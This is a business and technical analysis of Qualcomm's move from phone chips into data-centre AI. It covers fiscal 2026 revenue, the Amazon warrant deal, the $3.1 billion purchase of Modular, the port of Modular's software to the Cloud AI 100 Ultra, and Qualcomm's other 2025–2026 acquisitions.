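Qualcomm earns most of its money from phone chips, and that business is shrinking. In the quarter to 27 September 2026, its handset revenue fell 26% from a year earlier to $5.14 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). Qualcomm wants data-centre sales to make up for the decline, but it is new to that market, and most developers already know Nvidia's software.

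### Phones, Apple and the price of memory

Qualcomm's revenue fell 3% to $43.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. The breakdown below adds the September quarter to the nine-month figures in Qualcomm's quarterly report. The 2025 column also uses figures from TelecomLead's *Qualcomm Reports $44.3 bn Revenue in Fiscal 2025*.

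| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handset chips | $27.8 billion | $24.1 billion | −13% |
| Car chips | $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion | +52% |
| Internet of things (IoT) | $6.6 billion | $7.1 billion | +8% |
| Licensing and other | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion | 0% |
| Total | $44.3 billion | $43.1 billion | −3% |

IoT is Qualcomm's category for most other devices, including PCs, smart glasses, industrial machines and Wi-Fi equipment.

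Apple is replacing Qualcomm's modems with its own. On Qualcomm's July earnings call (Qualcomm, 2026), Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon put the company's fiscal 2026 revenue from Apple at about $7.5 billion, which chief financial officer Akash Palkhiwala called "a fair range of estimate". That is almost a third of handset revenue. Palkhiwala expected the Apple business to halve between the September and December quarters. By November, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal, Qualcomm assumed no Apple chip sales in its fiscal 2027 guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the July forecast unless the decline has sped up.

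High memory prices are hurting the rest of the phone business. Data centres are buying so much memory that its price has risen, and phone makers have responded by raising their own prices and cutting production. Global phone shipments fell 20%, to a 14-year low, according to Prior. In July Palkhiwala said the weak market had cut Qualcomm's Android revenue by 20% from a year earlier and was costing the company more than $1.50 a share. Qualcomm's adjusted earnings for fiscal 2026 fell 12% to $10.54 a share. Phone sales may recover when memory gets cheaper, but the Apple revenue is unlikely to come back.

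### The data-centre plan

Qualcomm presented its plan at an investor day in New York on 24 June 2026, a couple of hours after announcing the Modular deal. In the press release for the event, chief executive Cristiano Amon said the company would "evolve into a platform company" (Qualcomm, 2026). The plan has four product lines, with start dates given in the investor-day slides and on the July call.

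| Product | Start of revenue | Announced customers |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity chips, which move data between processors and servers | fiscal 2026 | Amazon; an unnamed hyperscaler |
| Custom silicon, designed for one customer | October to December 2026 | two unnamed hyperscalers; Amazon |
| AI accelerators using high-bandwidth compute (HBC) | mid-2027 | Microsoft |
| Server CPUs, starting with the C1000 | April to September 2028 | Meta |

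ABI Research lists Meta and Microsoft, two hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres), as "customer wins", but it is unclear how firm their orders are. Qualcomm had an earlier customer, the Saudi AI company HUMAIN, for its existing AI200 and AI250 accelerators. Futurum Group's *Qualcomm Q4 FY 2025* reports that HUMAIN planned to install 200 megawatts of equipment starting in 2026.

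The largest agreement came on 8 September, after the Modular deal had closed. It covers custom inference chips and optical networking, according to CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking*. Amazon received warrants, which give it the right to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares. It earns this right gradually as it buys up to $60 billion of chips, according to *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (Stanciuc, 2026). The $60 billion seems to be a ceiling rather than a commitment, since "up to" suggests a limit and Amazon would hardly need a reward for purchases it was already bound to make. However, *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* (Lilly, 2026) describes it as a commitment running through 2036.

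KSL's *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* values the shares at about $4 billion. The warrants' cost to Qualcomm depends on the price Amazon must pay per share. If that price is close to zero, the warrants amount to a discount of nearly 7% on the full $60 billion. If it is close to the September share price, Amazon gains only if Qualcomm's shares rise.

It is also unclear who the two custom-silicon customers are. Amazon may be one, since Qualcomm had already started making wafers for both in July. When an analyst asked about US restrictions on China, Amon replied that Qualcomm's current projects were not restricted and compared them with those of other companies "providing solutions for China". His answer suggests a Chinese customer, though he did not say so.

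### Targets and results so far

Qualcomm wants $40 billion of revenue outside handsets in fiscal 2029, made up of $10 billion from cars, over $14 billion from IoT and over $15 billion from data centres. Its previous target, set in 2024, was $22 billion and included nothing from data centres, which therefore account for most of the increase.

The car target looks within reach, since car chips brought in $1.99 billion in the September quarter, a rate of almost $8 billion a year. The IoT target is harder because revenue has to double in three years and grew only 8% in the last year, although a contract to equip SpaceX's planned US mobile network from 2027 should help. Data-centre revenue would have to grow about fiftyfold from the $0.3 billion that Qualcomm estimated in June for fiscal 2026.

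Losses have so far grown faster than data-centre revenue. In its accounts for the first nine months of fiscal 2026, Qualcomm grouped the data-centre business with a smaller unit that serves governments. Together they lost $419 million before tax on revenue of $353 million, compared with a loss of $15 million on revenue of $152 million a year earlier. The data-centre business probably accounts for most of the change, because Qualcomm bought Alphawave in December 2025 and has been spending on accelerators and CPUs that it can't sell yet.

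Qualcomm's next milestone is $5 billion of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027. Prior reports that Qualcomm began shipping AI processors to cloud data centres in October and expects more than $650 million of data-centre revenue in the December quarter. The other three quarters would then have to average about $1.45 billion. Two large cloud customers account for most of the $5 billion, so a delay at either one could cause Qualcomm to miss the target. Qualcomm will report its December-quarter results on 2 February 2027.

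Qualcomm is counting on that $5 billion from data centres to help replace its revenue from Apple. It expects revenue outside handsets to grow by more than 60% in fiscal 2027. That is an increase of about $7.9 billion, slightly more than it received from Apple the year before. Without data centres, only about $3 billion of that growth would remain, from cars and IoT.

Custom chips also have a lower gross margin than Qualcomm's other chips. The chip division's gross margin is normally 48% to 50%. Palkhiwala told Rasgon that the first data-centre revenue would carry a "significantly lower" margin and reduce the division's average by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. If data centres supply about an eighth of chip revenue in fiscal 2027, the new business would have a gross margin of roughly 35%. Qualcomm still expects custom silicon to raise the division's operating margin, presumably because each project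 needs less selling and general development work than a chip for the open market.

### Memory, power and the cost of a token

Qualcomm is betting that memory and power will limit inference more than arithmetic will. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon* reports that Amon expects generating tokens with the least power to matter most in AI.

Decoding for one user is limited by memory speed, so each token takes at least as long as reading the model's weights. Nvidia's B200 takes 8.75 milliseconds to read 70 billion one-byte weights, which limits a single user to about 114 tokens a second. A chip with twice the memory speed would take 4.4 milliseconds, raising the limit to about 229 tokens a second. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would have the same effect on the B200.

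The energy follows from the time. Suppose the chip and its cooling draw 1,000 watts. One token then takes 8.75 joules, and a million tokens take 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 19 cents of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chip serves 50 users together, it reads the weights once for all of them, and the electricity for a million tokens drops to about 0.4 cents. (This leaves out the KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens.)

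Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. SemiAnalysis estimates the price of an H100 at $1.17 an hour, of which a 1,000-watt draw would account for about 8 cents, or 7%. Performance per watt matters more when a data centre can't get more power. HUMAIN's planned 200 megawatts could run 200,000 accelerators at 1,000 watts each. A chip that produced twice as many tokens per joule would let the owner sell twice as many tokens from the same site, spreading the cost of the building and grid connection over more tokens.

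HBC is Qualcomm's attempt at such a chip. It combines computing circuits with dense memory, so data travels a shorter distance, which in principle makes reading faster and uses less energy per byte. By July Qualcomm had taped out the first version, meaning it had finished the design for manufacturing. Amon promised demonstrations on working chips "in the coming quarters". Until then, Qualcomm is the only source for the performance claims. ABI Research points out that many of the headline figures from the investor day are internal estimates, and recommends that Qualcomm submit its chips to independent benchmarks such as MLPerf Inference, as AMD and Nvidia do.

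Even if HBC works as planned, it won't speed up every kind of inference. Processing a long prompt is usually limited by computing speed, so faster memory helps little. Amon responds that inference is becoming "disaggregated", with different chips handling different stages. One chip could process the prompt and an HBC accelerator could generate the answer.

That design makes software more important, because the same model has to run on both chips and the first has to pass its KV cache to the second in a usable form. If the first chip is Nvidia's, Qualcomm needs software that works on both makers' hardware. Qualcomm hasn't given this as a specific reason for buying Modular, but Amon said on the July call that Modular would give developers an open environment for "heterogeneous compute", meaning systems that mix different kinds of chips.

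### Qualcomm's stated reasons

On the same call Amon said that Modular would help Qualcomm offer a complete set of software for data centres and devices. He also described a larger ambition to move the industry's AI software "from closed to open systems". Palkhiwala emphasised Modular's "world-class team". According to the quarterly report, Modular should strengthen Qualcomm's "software foundation" in data centres and at the edge (in phones, cars and other devices).

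The business case behind these statements seems to assume that buyers avoid accelerators without good software, that such software takes years to build, that Modular already has it along with the people who wrote it, and that one layer of software can serve phones, cars and data centres. Some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

### Do buyers avoid chips without good software?

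ABI Research writes that the industry has long seen CUDA, more than Nvidia's accelerators, as the company's strongest protection against competitors. Developers use CUDA for nearly all of today's models, and almost all cloud providers tune inference with tools built on it. AMD's experience also supports this view. Hu and colleagues found that its MI355X could slightly outperform Nvidia's B200 at matrix multiplication, but only with kernels that few people know how to write.

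Qualcomm's customers are evidence against it. HUMAIN made its plans in 2025, before the Modular deal. Both custom-silicon customers had placed purchase orders by the time of the July call, and Meta and Microsoft had signed up before Qualcomm owned Modular. When Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked about further customers, Amon replied that many of them "want to see silicon" before deciding, and didn't mention software as an obstacle.

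Better software also wouldn't raise sales quickly if Qualcomm can't make enough chips. Amon told analysts in November, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue" (Wheatley, 2026, *The chips are down*).

But these early customers are unusual. A hyperscaler can assign a team of engineers to a chip that is hard to use, whereas a company renting ten accelerators will probably choose one that already runs its model. The premise therefore seems right for most of the market, including nearly all the buyers Qualcomm hasn't yet reached, but it is much weaker for Qualcomm's largest customers.

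### Would it take years to build?

If Qualcomm had started building software like Modular's from scratch in 2026, its first HBC accelerator would probably have been ready before the software. Qualcomm plans to launch the accelerator in mid-2027, about a year after it bought Modular. Modular took four and a half years to build its software and spent at least $230 million more than it earned. Even for Nvidia's H100, open-source attention kernels took two years to reach peak speed.

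Qualcomm bought Modular mostly to save time, as money was not the constraint. It spent $2.6 billion on research and development in the June quarter, and the $3.1 billion it paid for Modular equals about three and a half months of spending at that rate.

Qualcomm may well have needed less time, though, because it already had AI software for its own chips and could build on open-source projects such as vLLM, Triton and MLIR. By Modular's account, HTEC's port to Google's TPU took only months, which shows that a port can be quick once the underlying platform exists, but not that the platform itself can be built quickly.

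AI systems that write kernels could shorten the work further, if newer models do better than the one tested in *KernelGenBench*.

### Did Qualcomm have to buy the company?

Modular had working software, but independent tests of it gave mixed results. By August 2026, Modular had thoroughly tested some GPUs for serving, but none of them were Qualcomm's.

A more awkward objection is that Modular had already promised to make Mojo open source, so Qualcomm could have waited a few months, used the language for free and paid Modular or HTEC to add support for its chips.

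That would have been far cheaper, but it would have given Qualcomm less control. MAX had a more restrictive licence than the one planned for Mojo. An independent Modular would also have had to divide its engineers' time between chipmakers, and the larger ones would probably have come first. As Modular's owner, Qualcomm can assign its engineers to HBC before the chip is on sale and show them confidential designs that it might hesitate to share with a company that also works with AMD and Nvidia.

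Modular's people are harder to replace than its code. Lattner already did much of what Qualcomm needs when he worked on compilers for Google's TPU. The four-year condition on some executives' shares suggests that Qualcomm also considered the people harder to replace.

Buying Modular also stopped a rival from buying it. AMD, for example, could have used a team that already knew its GPUs well. Nobody at Qualcomm has given this as a motive, but it would be a normal consideration.

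### Can one layer serve phones, cars and data centres?

This premise matters more to Qualcomm than to most chipmakers because Qualcomm sells to so many markets. On the July call, Amon said Qualcomm had more than 38,000 industrial customers and reached another 30 million users through Arduino and Edge Impulse, two makers of developer tools that it owns. If all of them could use the same software, Qualcomm could spread the software's cost over tens of billions of dollars of chip sales. ABI Research calls Modular's software "a near-ideal fit" for this range of products.

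Memory speed limits phones much as it limits servers. A phone running a model with 3 billion four-bit weights has to read 1.5 gigabytes for every token. If its memory delivers 80 gigabytes a second, each read takes about 19 milliseconds, which limits the phone to 53 tokens a second. Shrinking weights or fusing operations helps the phone for the same reason it helps a server.

The details differ a lot between products, however. A server handles many users at once, so its software relies heavily on batching their requests and sharing memory between them. A phone serves one user on battery power, often with an NPU that needs its own kernels. Software in a car may also have to pass safety checks. Qualcomm could share the programming language, much of the compiler and the description of each model across these products, but engineers would still have to write and tune the demanding kernels for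 each kind of chip.

This premise also has the weakest evidence. Modular built its business on software for CPUs and data-centre GPUs, and in September 2026 its work on Snapdragon, Qualcomm's main line of phone and PC chips, was still in progress.

### Customers that write their own software

Hyperscalers that design their own chips also tend to write the software for them. Google did so for its TPU years before Modular existed. A company that orders a custom chip from Qualcomm probably also plans to write its own software, because it knows which models it will run and doesn't need to attract outside programmers to the chip.

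ABI Research takes the opposite view, arguing that a neutral layer should appeal to hyperscalers with custom chips because it would make Qualcomm's accelerators easier to install alongside their own. Modular announced support for Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium in August 2026, but there is no public sign that either company has replaced its own compiler with Modular's.

The objection is strong for the $5 billion in revenue Qualcomm expects in fiscal 2027. Most of it comes from two custom-chip customers who ordered before the purchase closed, so Modular can have had little to do with it. Modular matters more for the next $10 billion, which Amon expects to come from further custom chips, HBC accelerators and CPUs. Server CPUs already run a wide range of software, so Qualcomm needs Modular most for the accelerators.

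If Modular's software added $2 billion a year to Qualcomm's accelerator sales at the company's usual gross margin, gross profit would rise by about $1 billion a year. That would cover the $3.1 billion price in roughly three years, not counting the cost of running Modular. The extra sales would be about an eighth of the data-centre target for fiscal 2029, which is plausible if HBC performs well and customers other than the hyperscalers also buy the accelerators.

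## Does Modular's software run on Qualcomm's own chips?

Modular's software runs on Qualcomm's older data-centre card, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, well enough to serve a modern language model. On the newer AI200, it had run only one very small model by August 2026. The first accelerator built on high-bandwidth compute (HBC) isn't due until mid-2027. When Qualcomm announced the purchase, it promised "optimal day-zero performance" on its new AI hardware, meaning models would run at full speed from the day a chip came out. No public result has shown this on a new chip so far.

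Software for a new chip usually starts as a demonstration run by its makers. It may then become a preview that outsiders can try at their own risk, and finally a supported product with instructions, fixes and technical help. Modular's announcements, like many others, often don't distinguish clearly between these stages.

### What developers used before

Qualcomm already offered supported AI software, but with separate tools for separate chips. On phones and PCs, developers program the Hexagon NPU through a kit called QNN. jvoltci's *Qualcomm Hexagon*, a set of programmer's notes, describes how QNN turns a model into a binary file for the NPU. An app can also use QNN indirectly, through a general framework such as ONNX Runtime. The NPU works best with 8-bit numbers, so developers usually have to compress a model first, and may have to train it with the compression in mind to keep it accurate.

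AI Hub, a website Qualcomm launched in 2024, makes some of this easier. It offers models that Qualcomm has already prepared for its chips. Developers can also upload their own model, have it compiled for a particular device, and measure its speed on a real phone or PC that Qualcomm hosts.

The data-centre cards have their own software kit, the Cloud AI SDK. Qualcomm describes three steps: export the model to ONNX, a common file format for AI models, compile it into a program file for the card, then run that file and connect it to the application. According to Qualcomm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the compiler also accepts PyTorch and TensorFlow models, but the company prefers ONNX because it covers more operations.

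Compiling a large model this way takes a lot of memory. Qualcomm's *Prerequisites* sets a minimum of 512 GB for compiling and recommends 768 GB, while 32 GB is enough for a computer that only runs compiled models. The requirement covers settings such as batch size and context length, which suggests that changing them can require recompiling.

Some users had to add their own software to Qualcomm's kit. The National Research Platform, a US academic computing network, packaged the kit with vLLM so that researchers could serve language models on its Qualcomm cards, according to its *Cloud AI 100* guide.

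Developers' main complaint about NPU software is that they can change little of it. Kits like QNN restrict how a model can be compressed, and llama.cpp's developers wrote their own Hexagon kernels. Ahn reported that Lattner, speaking at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in September, repeated his complaint that each hardware team had to build its own software from scratch, which describes Qualcomm's position fairly well.

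### Why an NPU is harder to program than a GPU

Memory is the first difficulty. On a GPU, a fast kernel explicitly copies data into shared memory, but a kernel that skips this step still runs tolerably well because caches keep recently used data close by. On the Cloud AI 100, the program has to move data between the main memory and a fast store inside each core. A separate circuit does the copying, so a good kernel fetches the next piece of data while it computes on the current one, though the core sits idle if the programmer gets the timing wrong.

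Each Qualcomm core has a lot of fast on-chip memory by GPU standards. Qualcomm's *Cloud AI 100 Ultra* lists up to 576 MB across 64 cores per card, or 9 MB per core, though a kernel may not be able to use all of it for its own data. Each processor in Nvidia's B200 GPU has 228 KB of shared memory. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes 32 MB, which is too big for one Qualcomm core but could be split across 16 cores at 2 MB each. A tile size chosen for a GPU would leave most of each core's memory unused.

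The second difficulty is the vector unit. GPU programmers write code for a single number, and the hardware runs it in thousands of threads. An instruction for Hexagon's vector unit handles 128 bytes at once, or 64 numbers of 16 bits each, and the programmer or compiler has to arrange the data to fit. A list of 1,000 such numbers fills 15 vectors and leaves 40, which have to be handled separately.

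GPU and Cloud AI 100 programs also divide work differently. To add two lists of a million numbers, a GPU program might start 3,907 blocks of 256 threads and let the hardware distribute them. On one Cloud AI 100 chip, the program gives each of 16 cores 62,500 pairs to add in a loop. A GPU kernel that passes values between neighbouring threads needs a different design for the Cloud AI 100, even if it is written in Mojo.

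Finally, the matrix unit accepts data only in a special packed arrangement, and converting data to it takes time. As an invented example, suppose that in each step the vector unit needs 1 millisecond per token, while the matrix unit needs 0.1 milliseconds per token plus 2 milliseconds for the conversion. One token would take 1 millisecond on the vector unit and 2.1 on the matrix unit, but four tokens would take 4 milliseconds on the vector unit and 2.4 on the matrix unit. The vector unit is therefore the better choice for a single user, even though the matrix unit is the faster circuit, and the software needs kernels for both and a rule for switching between them.

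### The port shown in August 2026

Reyes and colleagues faced all of these problems when they moved Mojo and MAX to the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, the first non-GPU accelerator that Modular supported. The card holds four chips, each with 16 cores and 32 GB of memory.

LLVM already had a code generator for Hexagon, so the engineers did not need a new one. They kept Modular's interface for finding devices, copying data and starting kernels, but changed how it divides and queues work. Mojo kernels take separate, typed inputs, while Qualcomm's software expects a single list of memory addresses. The engineers would normally have added a compiler stage to convert between the two, but Mojo can inspect a kernel's inputs during compilation, so they wrote the conversion in Mojo itself.

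Modular chose not to imitate a GPU's threads on the NPU. For simpler operations, it separates the calculation from the loop that applies it, so the same calculation can run under a different loop on each kind of chip. For the more demanding operations, matrix multiplication and attention, engineers wrote new kernels specifically for Qualcomm's hardware.

| Model | Weights | Reported time | Reported speed |
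|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | a few days to get running, about three weeks to tune | 6.7 times a PyTorch version on the same hardware |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | under six months from first kernel to live service | "on par" with existing software for the card |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token | a couple of days | not published |

The GPT-2 result is probably less impressive than it looks. MAX was at first 1.6 times slower than the PyTorch version, and tuning then made it about 11 times faster. Much of the gain came from launching fewer kernels and hiding driver delays, which matter a lot for a tiny model and much less for a large one. Gemma is the more useful test, and MAX only matched the software customers already had. Reyes and colleagues published no Gemma figures for tokens per second, power use or cost, and no comparison with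 a GPU.

At two bytes each, Gemma's weights take about 60 GB, so the engineers split them across the card's four chips, which have to combine their partial results in every layer. Qualcomm's communication library runs these exchanges through the host computer, which adds a delay. In a model with 60 layers, an extra 50 microseconds per layer would add 3 milliseconds to every token. Reyes and colleagues list this delay among the things they still have to reduce.

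They also shrank the weights to a 6-bit format, which cuts the data the chips must read by roughly 60%, and added speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts three tokens at a time. On this card, speculative decoding also makes the matrix unit worth using, because the large model processes four tokens at a time instead of one.

It is not entirely clear how long the port took. Reyes and colleagues give a figure of "under six months", but they also write that they went from a working Mojo to serving Gemma in "under a quarter". The second period is shorter even though it seems to start earlier, since Mojo has to work on a chip before anyone can write Mojo kernels for it. Six months is the safer figure for planning.

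The port also began before Qualcomm owned Modular. The purchase closed three weeks before the conference, and the engineers spent the last three weeks of the port on speculative decoding and the 26-billion-weight model. The larger Gemma must therefore have been running by about the closing date, after months of work that probably began before the June announcement. So Qualcomm could get a port without buying the company. Ownership may still speed up the next one, and Reyes and colleagues credit much of their progress to direct access to Qualcomm's engineers.

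### Can outsiders use it?

Outsiders can apparently use the port only through Modular's own service. Reyes and colleagues write that it is "serving tokens in Modular cloud today", but they don't say which of the service's models run on Qualcomm's cards, how much traffic the cards handle, or how to install the software on a card of one's own. Its use in the cloud service makes the port more than a stage demonstration, but there is too little public detail to call it a supported product for people who own the hardware.

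Qualcomm's *Development Hardware*, a page from November 2026, lists Amazon's AWS and a smaller provider, Cirrascale, as places to rent a Cloud AI 100 card. But AWS offers the Standard version, while Modular's port was for the Ultra, and the page is for the older Cloud AI SDK.

Modular went further in its conference summary, saying that the platform "now supports" both the Cloud AI 100 and Dragonfly, Qualcomm's newer family of data-centre products. This overstated its support for Dragonfly. On the same day, Reyes and colleagues reported that Mojo compiled for the AI200 and GPT-2 ran on it, but that they were still testing and tuning the rest. GPT-2 is a small model, and Gemma 4 31B has 250 times as many weights. NAND Research was right to describe the hardware-neutral layer as established "at least on paper".

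The Cloud AI 100 can't be used to test the day-zero promise, because it isn't new. Kennedy (2026), in *Here is Why the Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 is Not Everywhere*, noted in May that the cards had "been out for some time".

### HBC, phones, PCs and cars

HBC will be a fairer test of Modular's software. To pass, the software would need to run current models at close to the hardware's full speed when the accelerator launches in mid-2027. If that work takes six months, as it did for Gemma, engineers would have to start writing kernels by about January 2027. That looks feasible, since Qualcomm plans to show working HBC chips before the launch, and engineers can write some code on a simulator even earlier.

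How much existing code engineers can reuse depends on the chip's design. The AI200 is a successor to the Cloud AI 100, with more memory, faster matrix arithmetic and direct support for FP8 and BF16, two number formats in which developers often publish models. Many of the existing kernels should carry over to it. HBC changes the connection between computing circuits and memory, which an NPU kernel has to manage explicitly. Even if the cores stay similar, engineers will probably have to choose new tile sizes and rewrite the code that moves data. Reyes and colleagues list the AI200, AI250 and AI300 as the next accelerators in the joint work, but give no dates for finished software.

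The plans for phones and PCs are less advanced. At the September summit, Lattner presented plans to extend Modular's software from data-centre accelerators to Snapdragon PCs and other devices. Ahn reports that the work had begun, but mentions no preview or release date. Modular and Microsoft are also working on a version of Mojo that runs directly on Windows. It would help owners of Snapdragon PCs, but it might run on the CPU without being able to use the NPU.

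Snapdragon's NPU belongs to the same Hexagon family as the cores in the Cloud AI 100, so the code generator should be a good starting point, but the surrounding hardware differs. In a second report from the summit, Ahn (2026) describes the NPU in Qualcomm's latest phone chip, which has 12 scalar cores, 8 vector cores and a new circuit for element-wise operations (those applied to each number separately). It also has 50% more shared memory than its predecessor, so more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. Lilly (2026), in *Qualcomm's NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones*, reports that the NPU supports models with 30 billion weights if they use only some of those weights for each token. MAX would need kernels for the new circuit, different rules for dividing up memory, and a way to run without a server's large batches.

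No schedule has been announced for running Modular's software on Qualcomm's car chips. However, the Linux kernel documentation's *Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 (AIC100)* puts the SA9000P, part of Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride system for assisted driving, in the same product family as the data-centre cards. Porting the software to that chip might therefore be fairly easy, apart from the safety checks.

### What happens to the older tools?

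Qualcomm has not announced whether it will merge QNN, the Cloud AI SDK and AI Hub with Modular's software or retire them. Lattner now leads Qualcomm's AI software strategy for devices and data centres, so he is responsible for both sets of tools.

Qualcomm is unlikely to retire its older tools quickly. The documentation for its AI appliance, a boxed system for companies that want to run models on their own sites, lists the Cloud AI SDK among the installed software. Phone apps depend on QNN, and Modular has no finished replacement. Modular's port also relies on Qualcomm's existing software to start kernels and pass data between chips. Most likely, MAX and Mojo will gradually replace the upper layers, where developers prepare models and write kernels, while Qualcomm keeps its drivers and communication library underneath. Until Qualcomm publishes a plan, developers shipping products on Snapdragon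 still have to use the older tools.

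## Where does Modular fit among Qualcomm's purchases of 2025 and 2026?

Modular was the largest of at least nine businesses that Qualcomm bought in the ten months to July 2026, and it accounted for almost half of their combined cost of roughly $6.5 billion. Qualcomm already designed its own AI accelerators, but it bought much of the other technology for its data-centre plan, including the connections between chips and, with Modular, the software.

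| Company | Agreed | Closed | Price | What it makes | Business it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autotalks | first agreed in 2023 | about June 2025 | not disclosed | chips that let vehicles exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment | cars |
| Edge Impulse | March 2025 | probably by October 2025 | not disclosed | tools for training small AI models on sensor data | IoT |
| Alphawave | June 2025 | 18 December 2025 | $2.3 billion | high-speed connections between chips; custom silicon | data centres |
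| Arduino | 7 October 2025 | by July 2026 | not disclosed | small computer boards and the tools to program them | IoT |
| Ventana Micro Systems | December 2025 | probably December 2025 | not disclosed | RISC-V processor designs | CPUs for several markets |
| Modular | 24 June 2026 | 28 July 2026 | $3.1 billion | software for running AI models on different chips | data centres, later devices |

Some of the closing dates are estimates. TelecomTalk reported the completion of the Autotalks deal together with the Alphawave offer, and Yahoo Finance's *Qualcomm wraps up $2.4bn acquisition of Alphawave Semi* dates that offer to June 2025. MergerLinks (2025) gives the date of the Arduino agreement but no closing date. Qualcomm must have owned Arduino by July 2026, when Amon counted Arduino's users among those Qualcomm could reach.

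Press reports put Alphawave's price at $2.4 billion, which was probably the value of the original offer. Qualcomm recorded a price of $2.3 billion, mostly in shares, with $301 million in cash. That excludes the $293 million of executives' shares that counts as pay, while the $3.1 billion price for Modular includes all of its executives' shares. Counted the same way, Alphawave cost about $2.6 billion.

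### The seven other businesses

Besides Alphawave, Qualcomm bought seven businesses for $1.1 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, an average of about $160 million. It did not name them in its quarterly report. Ventana is almost certainly one of them, and Arduino probably is too. The purchases of Edge Impulse and Autotalks probably closed too early to be included, since the nine months began on 29 September 2025.

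Most of these deals, measured by value, had probably closed by the end of December 2025. Qualcomm's balance sheet for the December quarter shows that goodwill rose by $2.83 billion between the end of September and 28 December, of which $2.21 billion came from Alphawave. The remaining $615 million or so is more than four-fifths of the $737 million that Qualcomm had recorded for the seven businesses by June. Later revisions to Alphawave's accounts could change this estimate a little.

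Qualcomm assigned $661 million of the seven businesses' goodwill to its main chip division, which sells to phone, car and IoT customers, and $76 million to data centres. It assigned all of Alphawave's goodwill to data centres. The smaller purchases were therefore mostly for Qualcomm's existing markets, while Alphawave and Modular were the two big purchases for its new data-centre market.

### What each company brings

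Alphawave mainly sells designs for SerDes, circuits that turn data into a fast stream of bits at one chip and back again at the next. Verdict also lists custom silicon and chiplets, small pieces of silicon combined in one package, among its products. Connectivity chips and custom silicon, two of the four product lines in Qualcomm's data-centre plan, are therefore close to what Alphawave was already selling. They are also the lines due to bring in revenue first. Alphawave's co-founder and chief executive, Tony Pialis, now runs Qualcomm's data-centre business.

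Ventana designs processors for RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). Any company may build a RISC-V processor without paying for the instruction set, but using Arm's requires a licence from Arm. Qualcomm said Ventana would help with both RISC-V and Oryon, its own family of Arm-compatible processor cores, according to ITPro's *Qualcomm completes $2.4 billion Alphawave Semi acquisition*. The same engineers can work on both because much of a fast core, such as its caches and the circuits that predict which instruction comes next, depends little on the instruction set.

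Arduino and Edge Impulse give Qualcomm access to developers who build small devices. Qualcomm (2025) described how Arduino's App Lab, an open-source development platform, would work with Edge Impulse's tools for tasks such as detecting people, spotting anomalies and recognising spoken keywords. For example, an engineer could record the sound of a factory pump, use Edge Impulse to train a model that detects changes in the sound, and test the model on an Arduino board. If the device goes into production, Qualcomm hopes to sell the chips for it. In its announcement, Qualcomm promised developers "a path towards global commercialization".

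Modular's users run large models on servers or write kernels for accelerators, and few of them would start with an Arduino board.

### Which pieces depend on each other

Arduino and Edge Impulse fit together directly, and neither needs Modular. A model that recognises one spoken word can fit in a few hundred kilobytes, so a developer doesn't have to batch requests or split the model across chips. Qualcomm expected Modular to strengthen "personal and industrial AI", among other areas, but Modular had only just begun working on Snapdragon chips by September 2026.

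Alphawave's products don't need Modular either. Connectivity chips carry data the same way whatever software produced it, and the large customers who order custom silicon probably write much of their own software. Ventana's RISC-V CPUs have little to do with Modular for now. Modular supports only x86 and Arm CPUs, and a RISC-V server would first need ordinary software such as operating systems and databases.

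Alphawave and Modular depend on each other in the accelerators. Chips that share a large model have to exchange partial results in every layer. If each token produces 5,000 two-byte numbers per layer, or 10 KB, and the connection carries 50 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 0.2 microseconds. If the software also needs 50 microseconds to start each exchange, a connection eight times as fast would save almost no time.

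A prompt of 2,000 tokens, by contrast, moves 20 MB per layer, which takes 400 microseconds on the slower connection and 50 on the faster one. Over 60 layers, the faster connection saves 21 milliseconds. These figures are invented, and real systems can overlap some of the transfers with computation. Alphawave's technology would therefore help most with long prompts and large batches, while answers to a single user would depend more on software that starts the exchanges quickly. Modular's engineers had trouble with slow starts to these exchanges on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra.

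If Modular's software disappoints, Qualcomm could still sell connectivity chips, custom silicon and server CPUs. Sales of the planned HBC accelerators would suffer most, because Qualcomm wants to sell them to customers who don't write their own software. A delay to HBC would hurt Modular less, at least at first, since its software already runs on other makers' chips.

Qualcomm also used the two large deals to hire managers, Pialis for data centres and Lattner for AI software. If the four-year service conditions on executives' shares at both companies run from the closing dates, they end in December 2029 and July 2030, both after the end of fiscal 2029, the target year for Qualcomm's data-centre revenue.

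### The talks with Tenstorrent

At about the same time, Qualcomm may have considered a much bigger purchase, that of Tenstorrent. Led by the processor designer Jim Keller, Tenstorrent makes AI accelerators and RISC-V processors. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had held early takeover talks with Intel and Qualcomm, according to The Next Web's *Intel and Qualcomm circle Tenstorrent as the NVIDIA-alternative trade comes due*. In June The Information reported that Qualcomm was in talks to buy it. Bashir (2026), in *Qualcomm is reportedly considering a Tenstorrent acquisition*, puts the price under discussion at $8 billion to $10 billion and notes that the talks could still fail.

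Speaking in Tokyo, Keller denied that Tenstorrent had been in acquisition talks with Qualcomm and said it was concentrating on its own business, according to Farooque (2026) in *Qualcomm's Tenstorrent Deal Looks Less Likely*, published on 6 July.

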